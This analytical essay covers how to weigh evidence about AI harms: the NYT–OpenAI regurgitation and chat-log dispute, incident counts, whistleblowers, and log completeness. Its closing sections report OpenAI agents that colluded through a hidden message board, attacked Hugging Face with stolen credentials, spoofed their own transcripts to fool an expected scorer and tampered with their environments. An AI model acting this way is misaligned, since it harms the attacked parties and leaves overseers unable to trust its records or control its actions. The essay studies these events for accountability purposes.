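A court did order it in the copyright suit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of the complaint contained 100 selected examples of what lawyers in the case call regurgitation, in which GPT-4 had produced several paragraphs of Times articles.

In its motion to dismiss parts of the case, OpenAI (2024) accused the Times of paying someone to "hack" its products. It said that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and were "highly anomalous results". OpenAI argued that the Times had exploited a bug and had fed the model portions of the articles it was trying to get the model to reproduce. It added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way."

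The Times replied in March 2024 that the hacking claim was "as irrelevant as it is false". It had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its articles, according to the extracts in *New York Times replies to OpenAI’s motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024), published by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that follows AI copyright cases.

Both sides had a point, because the examples bear on two different claims. One is that GPT-4 had retained Times articles closely enough to reproduce them. For that claim the number of attempts hardly matters. No one gets several paragraphs of a particular article by luck, even in 50,000 tries, and OpenAI's complaint about the number of tries takes for granted that the model produced the text. (OpenAI also said that nearly all of the passages were on other public websites, but that concerns where the model got the text, not whether it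 could reproduce it.)

The other claim is that ChatGPT competes with a Times subscription by giving readers the articles. OpenAI's objection to this claim is strong. If there were at least 20,000 attempts, the Times published at most one example for every 200, and those attempts used prompts that would mostly occur to someone who already had the article. Exhibit J therefore can't establish how often ordinary readers got Times text from ChatGPT. OpenAI's figure also calls for some caution because it comes from a party to the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the Times's consultant.

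Measuring ordinary use required examining ordinary conversations. The Times and the other publishers in the case asked for 120 million of them, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and offered 20 million.

The sample's size matters if copying is very rare. If ChatGPT reproduced a publisher's article in one conversation in ten million, a random sample of 20 million conversations would contain about two such cases and would have a 14% chance of containing none. A sample of 120 million would contain about 12. If the rate were one in a million, even the smaller sample would contain about 20.

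OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million chat logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that producing the logs would invade its users' privacy. This was the right result for anyone trying to estimate a rate. If OpenAI had run the search, the count would have depended on its search terms, and the publishers could not have checked what those terms missed.

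In a July 2026 motion, the publishers, filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), ask the court to penalize OpenAI over its handling of the sample. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it kept deleting logs after a court ordered it to preserve them, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Together, these make up nearly 9% of the sample. When OpenAI first delivered the conversations in December 2025, they contained more than 19 billion redactions, or about 1,000 per conversation, and Judge Wang called them "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January.

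News Plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could search. OpenAI had said it had no existing way to search a large set of logs for particular content. According to the motion, OpenAI had already built tools to do this, and searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples soon after the lawsuit began. These are one side's accusations, written to win a penalty, and many of the supporting details are blacked out in the public copy. The claims about deletions and redactions are easier to believe than the claims about motives, because the publishers take their numbers partly from OpenAI's own emails and from court hearings.

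Replacing 9% of a sample does no harm if the replacements resemble the originals. News Plaintiffs say the replacements differ, and that the final sample has too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages to answer a question and so used the publishers' current articles. If the replaced conversations had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the altered sample would show a little over half of the true amount. If the difference were smaller, the sample would still give a usable answer.

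The 20 million logs have other limits. They exclude business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The Exhibit J examples may have come through the API, since OpenAI searched for them there. If they did, the sample can neither confirm nor refute them. OpenAI also introduced a filter to block regurgitation, so a rate measured after the filter would understate the earlier rate. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

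In the July motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations. They also want the jury told that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, or would have if OpenAI had handled them properly. That instruction would be a legal version of assuming the worst when a source withholds evidence. If the court agrees, its finding will penalize OpenAI for how it treated the logs, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a measurement of how often ChatGPT copies the news.

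### Counting incidents

Lists of AI incidents collect failures from many sources, and people often cite their totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. But the number of entries depends on four things:

expected reports = uses × failure rate × chance that someone notices × chance that they report it

Suppose a system gets four times as many users, its failure rate halves, and newspapers become twice as likely to notice a failure. The number of reports will quadruple, even though each use is half as risky as before.

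The entries may not be comparable with each other either. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes an entry titled *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025). The incident it records is NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, a test of ten chatbots with prompts that NewsGuard wrote. The monitor therefore lists a test alongside injuries to people, and a group can raise the total by publishing more tests.

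METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published a more careful list in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It documents 44 incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some of these incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, agents escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a large amount of private information.

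Each well-documented case on METR's list is evidence that such behaviour occurs, and together the cases make it hard to argue that only one model is prone to it. They don't give a rate, which depends on how many tasks the agents carried out. The 44 incidents would be one in 227 if the agents had carried out 10,000 tasks, and about one in 23,000 if they had carried out a million. The list also isn't a sound basis for ranking the four companies unless readers know how closely each one monitors its agents, because a company that reads every log and shares what it finds will appear worse than one that rarely looks.

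Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 would add one entry to such a list, although The Decoder reports that it involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for the cause. Reruns would also help them estimate the missing failure rate, because they would know how many times they had tried.

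### "That case is not representative"

Developers often respond to a published failure by calling it unrepresentative. OpenAI described regurgitation as "a rare bug" in January 2024, two weeks after the Times sued. This can be a good objection if the critic has claimed a rate, and it applies to most of the percentages above, but it doesn't refute the claim that the failure happened.

It also doesn't show that the problem is small. A rare failure can still happen many times if a system is used heavily enough. In the invented case, the developer reports one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations. If the chatbot handles ten million conversations a month, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers in that time. The campaign group could publish a new one every day and the developer's figure could still be right.

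A developer that calls a case unrepresentative is making a claim about the other cases. It should be able to give the failure rate, the number of uses and how it looked for failures. If it has never looked, it doesn't know whether the case is unusual.

Large totals can mislead in the other direction, because almost anything that a billion people do will harm some of them. A thousand wrong answers about cinema times don't matter much. Even a thousand dangerous medical answers have to be compared with what the people who got them would have done without the chatbot. Some would have called a doctor, but others would have found equally bad advice through a search engine.

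Failures may also happen mostly to a few people. The developer's average includes the many users who would never type anything that could lead to a dangerous answer. If all the failures happen to one user in 10,000, and those users use the chatbot about as much as everyone else, an overall failure rate of one in a million means a rate of one in 100 for them.

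## How to judge whistleblowers, leaks and resignations

Prompting a chatbot, even thousands of times, may not reveal what its developer already knew about it. Employees sometimes know, because they see unpublished tests and hear managers decide what to do about the results. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter to OpenAI in which twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives repeated an account from The New York Times. According to that account, two employees warned executives, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

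### Which insiders speak

The public hears from a small and unusual share of a company's staff. Employees who trust their managers have little reason to speak out. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Several were sharply critical, but we would expect criticism from people with such concerns, whatever the average employee thought.

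Some people with concerns stay silent because they can't afford to speak. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but he couldn't have been sure it would. A colleague with the same worries and a large mortgage might have signed.

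Confidentiality terms also affect what people say when they do speak. A former employee can often publish an opinion but not a test result, so insiders' public statements contain a larger share of opinion than a full account of what they know would. Vagueness is therefore only weak evidence that a speaker has nothing specific to report.

### Documents, observations and forecasts

An authentic document shows what somebody wrote and when, and other people can check it. But someone chose which document to release, whether a leaker or the company itself. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a memo, supplied by OpenAI, in which an unnamed research leader tells staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo shows that a leader told staff this, but it is poor evidence that the statement is true, because OpenAI would be unlikely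 to give a reporter a memo admitting the opposite.

First-hand observation is worth more when the witness was close to the event, gives details and made a record at the time. The two OpenAI employees gave their warning before the breach, so hindsight can't have shaped it. If the account is right, executives had been told about the problem. That doesn't show the two employees are good at predicting incidents, because employees of a large company give many warnings and journalists look for the ones that came true.

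The most useful observations are ones that outsiders can repeat. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) mentions a Microsoft engineer who reported that the company's image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. Anyone with access to the product could test his claim, so his credibility hardly mattered.

Forecasts and opinions are the hardest to check, and they often come mixed with observations. When Jan Leike resigned as co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". He was in a position to know, and the company's records of who used its computers could confirm it. His complaint that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" was a judgement, and people who saw the same events could disagree with it.

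### What a costly statement proves

People tend to believe a whistleblower who has given up a job or a fortune, with good reason. Such a sacrifice is a costly signal, an act that someone who doubts the message is less likely to take because of what they would lose. Suppose an employee would lose her job for saying that the health chatbot failed its internal tests, and the chance that she speaks out is 10% if she believes it did and 0.5% if she doubts it. The likelihood ratio in favour of her sincerity, if she speaks out, is then 20.

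That ratio concerns what she believes, and she may be wrong. Suppose employees in her position would believe the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, perhaps because they saw only part of the results. Then:

chance that she speaks, if the claim is true = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 8.1%

chance that she speaks, if the claim is false = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%

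The likelihood ratio in favour of the claim itself is only 3.4.

| Price of speaking | Chance that a believer speaks | Chance that a doubter speaks | Ratio for sincerity | Ratio for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 15% | 2 | 1.5 |
| A job | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 3.4 |
| More than any doubter would pay | 10% | 0% | No limit | 4 |

The last column can't go above 4 (80% divided by 20%), however much she sacrifices. Once a reader is fairly sure a whistleblower is sincere, it is more useful to find out what she saw than what she gave up.

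Speakers can also have less to lose than it seems. Someone the company has already fired can't lose that job, and some speakers gain attention or settle a grievance. If a grudge raises the doubter's chance of speaking from 0.5% to 5%, the ratio for the claim falls to 1.5, the same as when speaking carries no risk.

The number of people who could have spoken out also matters. If 100 employees saw the tests and each formed a view independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one would speak out even if the claim were false. The campaign group's search for a bad transcript has the same problem, because trying more prompts makes it more likely to find one.

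Supporters of whistleblowers sometimes point to their record in exposing fraud. Cortese and colleagues cite a 2007 report from the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, that credits whistleblowers with detecting 43% of fraud cases in private corporations and professional auditors with 19%. These figures are a good reason to listen to insiders, but they count only detected frauds, so they can't show how many whistleblowers' allegations were wrong.

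### Several insiders, one rumour

Two insiders who saw different evidence and reached their conclusions separately would each multiply the odds by 3.4, or by about 11 together. If the second is repeating what the first said, the total stays at 3.4. A reader should therefore ask what each person saw that the others didn't.

News coverage makes this harder because one account can appear in many places. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* also describes the early warnings to OpenAI executives, but it relies on the same New York Times reporting that the House Democrats used. The three therefore count as one source for the warnings.

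Petitions raise the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, staff at the top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post in which one signatory, Jasmine Wang, put their number at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers. That many signatures is good evidence that the worry is common inside these companies. But the signatures aren't 1,386 separate pieces of evidence that the worry is justified, because the signatories had been reading about the same Hugging Face hack and talking to each other.

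### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote in his resignation statement, translated in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports that in October he told the New York City Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path.

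Most of this is judgement about the future, but Coxon also reported something he had observed. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but admit their fears in private. Colleagues can confirm or deny that. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The Greek site insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* adds that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10%.

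Hubinger's reply makes it much more likely that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately. It supports the forecast less, because Hubinger was also giving an opinion, and "more than 10%" could be far below "more likely than not". The two men were also estimating slightly different things, since humanity could lose control of AI without going extinct.

Coxon gave up his job, and there is little reason to doubt that he means what he says. He also described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, relayed by the Greek site reporter.gr in *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. It is less clear that his experience makes him a good forecaster. Pretraining researchers are well placed to see how quickly models improve, but less so to judge whether safeguards will hold or how governments will react.

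Researchers who expect disaster are more likely to resign over it, so people who resign will have gloomier forecasts on average than researchers in general.

Part of Coxon's alarm came from evidence that was already public. He described METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as a "holy s—" moment, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's account. A reader who has already weighed METR's findings shouldn't count Coxon's reaction to them as further evidence.

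### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, on October 1, 2026 (the date is from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher helping METR examine the Hugging Face attack, had passed on information from the company. They asked to see the employees' personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear.

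Each of the three describes a different reason for the dismissal. Balesni says that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Korbak says it was the way he communicated with METR, although he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, where he adds that "talking to METR was my job". Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

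OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond the work with an outside evaluator. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave for firing the three researchers were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. But a genuine leak inquiry would also start with the people who talked most to outsiders, who at OpenAI were likely to be outspoken safety researchers. And if the three had done different things, OpenAI would have given them different reasons. These facts fit both explanations fairly well, so they are weak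 evidence for either.

A comparison with other employees would be more informative. Korbak says that disappearing messages are common security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI kept employees who had used disappearing messages with outsiders but had never criticized the company, its stated reason for the firings is much more likely to be a pretext. If it fired such employees too, its account is more plausible. The House Democrats asked for some of the relevant facts, including what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired others for raising safety concerns.

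Records that might have settled the matter are missing on both sides. The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation, and any messages that disappeared can't be used to check what the researchers told Greenblatt. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees, as thezvi acknowledges, but outsiders can't check its claim.

The three researchers also sent OpenAI a letter asking it to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning visible and let staff talk openly with other safety researchers. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed. As thezvi points out, it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the reply is almost no evidence of its sincerity (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Clear written rules on how staff may work with outside groups, which the researchers also requested, would be more convincing because they would make it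 harder for OpenAI to punish staff who followed them.

The dismissals reveal very little about OpenAI's models, whatever its motive was. The researchers worried that new designs could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and whether they were right doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's grounds for firing them were good or invented.

### How the law changes who speaks

Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, so more people do it and each person's decision to speak is weaker evidence. Suppose protection raises the chance of speaking from 10% to 40% for an employee who believes the claim, and from 0.5% to 4% for one who doubts it. The likelihood ratio for a single employee's claim falls from 3.4 to 2.9. But if ten employees saw the tests, a reader can expect about three to speak if the claim is true and about one if it is false. Without protection, most likely one or none would speak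 in either case.

A lone whistleblower then means something quite different. If exactly one of the ten speaks, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the claim without protection and about 4 to 1 against it with protection, because the other nine could also have spoken safely. (This assumes that all ten know about the protection and trust it.)

Existing laws are much narrower than that example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. METR and Redwood Research, where Greenblatt then worked, are private organizations and fall outside those channels. Sayidali and colleagues, who are campaigning for stronger protection,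 criticize the law's threshold for safety disclosures, a "catastrophic" risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. (SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the law's own rules.)

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 these have included the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Once a worker shows that she made a protected report and was then treated worse, the employer has to prove that it acted for some other reason. The directive protects disclosure to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act. It offers little help to a worker who fears a risk that breaks no law.

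The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply a similar standard to AI companies. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

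These limits affect which allegations the public hears. Laws that protect reports to officials may produce good evidence that stays in government files. A high threshold also gives employees a reason to describe a moderate problem as a catastrophic one.

### Questions for the former employee

The former employee in the invented case says that the health chatbot's internal tests looked worse than the published figure of 0.01%. She probably can't rely on SB 53 for protection, since the developer may not train frontier models and the harm from bad health advice reaches users one at a time. So she may be unwilling to hand over documents, but she can still state her allegation in a way that others can check.

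An interviewer should first ask a former employee how she knows what she claims. She may have run the test, read the results or heard about them from someone else, in which case the interviewer needs to speak to that person. If a second former employee tells the same story, it matters whether he learned it from the same person.

Next, the interviewer should establish exactly what the test measured by asking for the date, the version of the chatbot, the number of questions, the number of failures and the testers' definition of a failure. The interviewer especially needs to know who wrote the questions and whether they meant to provoke mistakes. The source should also say whether the developer fixed the problem before release, and what she remembers of the tests that went well. If she saw only results that someone had flagged as alarming, her sample was already selected.

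Finally, the interviewer should ask where the record is. A regulator or a court could use the name of a report, the date of a meeting or the title of a dashboard to request the record, without the former employee having to take anything. It also helps to know who else saw the record and whether she wrote down her concerns at the time.

Suppose she answers that in March the developer put 2,000 difficult questions to the current version and reviewers marked 60 of the answers as dangerous. That 3% failure rate is 300 times the published figure, though the questions were much harder. The developer can no longer dismiss her account by saying that all testing turns up some problems. It has to confirm the numbers, deny them or decline to comment, and a false denial would be risky if the report exists and a court could order the company to produce it.

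## How to check whether transcripts and logs are complete

If a court orders the health chatbot's developer to hand over its internal tests and a year of conversation logs, the assessor no longer has to rely on anyone's account of those records. But a log holds only what somebody set the software to record, and people or programs may have deleted or changed some of that since.

### How records go missing before anyone asks for them

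Selective recording usually results from settings that an engineer chose to save money or protect privacy. The developer might store each answer but not the hidden instructions or web pages that shaped it, so nobody can later tell why the chatbot recommended a particular dose. It might delete conversations after 30 days, leaving nothing to check if a patient complains after three months. It might also exempt some sessions from recording, such as those of hospitals that pay for confidentiality, and those sessions could involve the sickest patients.

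The most damaging logging setting keeps only the conversations flagged by a classifier, which is software that here sorts conversations into worrying and harmless. Once the developer deletes the unflagged conversations, nobody can find out how many dangerous answers the classifier missed. Keeping a random 1% of the unflagged conversations would let reviewers estimate that number. Monitoring software does have flaws. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

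The assessor should also ask who can change or delete entries. If the system is an agent that works on a computer, it may be able to do so itself.

### Four checks

The first check is to compare the number of records with a total from a separate system, such as billing or network traffic. Say billing shows ten million conversations, while the log holds 9.9 million, of which 1,000 contain dangerous advice. The true rate then lies between two limits:

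lowest possible rate = 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01%

highest possible rate = (1,000 + 100,000) ÷ 10,000,000 = 1.01%

It is very unlikely that all the missing conversations were dangerous. But the assessor can't use the log to rule out the campaign group's figure of 1% without knowing why those conversations are missing.

Records kept by another organization are better still. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left in an outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. These matches were strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

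Next, the assessor looks for gaps in the records' numbering and timestamps. If conversations are numbered consecutively, a missing number means a missing record. If the numbers are random, the assessor relies on timestamps. A chatbot with ten million conversations a month handles about 14,000 an hour, so an hour with no records means that the service was down, the recording stopped or somebody removed the records. The assessor also checks for conversations that break off in the middle of an answer.

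The third check is to follow references. A complaint may cite a conversation, or a test report may mention an attachment, and the assessor looks for each one in the files. If a random sample of 60 references all lead to a record, the share of missing records is probably below 5%, because at 5% the chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. (This works only if the references are typical. Staff may take more care to keep conversations that someone has complained about.)

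Finally, the assessor asks what search terms, dates and exclusions the developer used to build the dataset, and who ran the search. A dataset can pass the other three checks and still lack relevant records because the search was badly chosen.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Outside investigators ran several of these checks on OpenAI's records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, joined under contract by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work.

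OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. The investigators relied mainly on the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They didn't have all of this material at the start.

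| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, since they didn't know how complete the data were |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so | The set held only a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 in all | The set held the vast majority of the activity in the period |

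They reached the second conclusion by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the writers of only three of those. Fifteen is a small sample, but OpenAI repeated the search with about 300 such messages and put the share whose writers could be found at roughly 30%.

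OpenAI made this worse by building the first set from a search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Agents that read the message board but stayed out of the attack were less likely to be included, so the set couldn't show what share of the agents attacked. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had accessed the main board during the tests. Wijk and colleagues used that set to estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

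They then repeated the trace with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six, but could not attribute the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity. Both estimates are reasonable, but a sample of 100 leaves them imprecise. Finding 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%.

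Most of the missing activity was lost when an agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state or when a transcript stopped early. These losses may not have been random, because the investigators saw weak evidence that some resets followed the agents' own attempts to tamper with their environment. If so, the missing activity disproportionately includes the behaviour that was most important to see.

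The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the estimates were typically within 12 seconds, although the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates showed that a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on July 12, but the investigators don't know why.

On August 3 the investigators asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI accepted, saying that the rest would take substantial extra time to assemble. The investigators' next draft, on August 7, stated that the transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. On August 12 OpenAI confirmed the problem and invited them back to analyze a more complete set. Their freedom to publish the limitation may have helped them get the data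 more than their request did.

### Records that the agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agents had spoofed entries, so the record of an action didn't match what had happened. According to their recorded reasoning, the agents expected an automated scorer to read the transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 50% did under looser definitions.

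The investigators found only small-scale spoofing that was easy to spot. This is limited reassurance, because a search tends to find obvious spoofing, and theirs missed at least one case that they knew about from elsewhere. Their better argument is that any agents that progressed to convincing forgeries should have made some attempts of intermediate quality first, and the investigators saw none.

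The message board is harder to check. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages before July 13 but never saw one succeed. They had no transcripts from the following week, so they can't rule out changes made then. They think such changes are unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make them.

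### An investigation done largely by AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked parts of it by hand, but write that they had to defer to it "to a substantial extent".

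About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model that the investigators used to review them, and that model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under a harmless-sounding description. The model's analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had the model review the case again, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. The investigators found no specific case of the model lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

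Some findings depend on the model's judgement more than others. A text search produced the list of agents that used the message board, so the figure of 1,200 hardly depends on that judgement. The counts of 700 attackers and 96 spoofed transcripts come from the model's classifications, so they could be too high or too low. Explanations of why a particular agent did something are the least reliable. People, or a model from another developer, could reread a random sample of the transcripts to measure the bias.

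### The terms, and whether they prevented independence

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The questions left out three things METR wants such investigations to examine: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour.

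OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. It also gave feedback on the drafts, and the investigators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This partly offsets OpenAI's power to redact, because if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important without a note, the investigators could have changed the statement and readers would have known. The statement doesn't cover changes of tone or questions that nobody was allowed to ask.

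In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms wasn't independent. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, held the power to redact, supplied the computing power and will decide whether the same investigators get access next time. It can take credit for outside scrutiny that it controlled. Some critics think METR should have withdrawn when it could not examine how the agents' cooperation began. Others want a neutral body with legal powers, like the one that investigates air crashes in the United States.

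The investigators had answered some of this in their report. They took no payment apart from the credits, set out the restrictions in detail, and described OpenAI as forthcoming with answers and data. They also think it is very valuable to bring in outsiders while a company is still working out what happened. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had little more than the two companies' own accounts.

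The critics are right about the terms, but the terms don't damage every finding equally. A report that describes 700 agents attacking another company, and others falsifying their own records, has plainly not had all the bad news taken out. What it reports as absent deserves more caution. For example, the investigators found few signs that agents were trying to deceive humans, but they were relying on a sympathetic AI reader and on records from a period that OpenAI had chosen. (How to secure better publication terms is a matter for the contract, before an audit starts.)

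### OpenAI's account beside theirs

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. It is shorter than the investigators' report, at 37 pages to their 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but it covers a much longer period and includes warnings that came before the attack. OpenAI writes that agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, and that an internal team noticed some of this activity around May 26. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop it.

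Those admissions are easier to believe because they are against OpenAI's interest. But the investigators had no mandate to confirm them or to look for other warnings that OpenAI might have left out.

The two reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve the test, and says the models expected Hugging Face to hold relevant material, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, so they had little need to steal answers. OpenAI's wording is loose enough to fit both explanations, but the difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents trying to deceive the scorer.

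The reports agree on the main dates and on which model caused most of the damage. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate inquiries would be, because both reports used OpenAI's records and OpenAI drew on the investigators' work. Hugging Face's account is a better check on what the reports say about the attack, since it rests on evidence from the company's own systems.

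Forlini also points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt the agents received. The investigators only summarize it, saying that each agent had to use one specified vulnerability and would fail if it used another route.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

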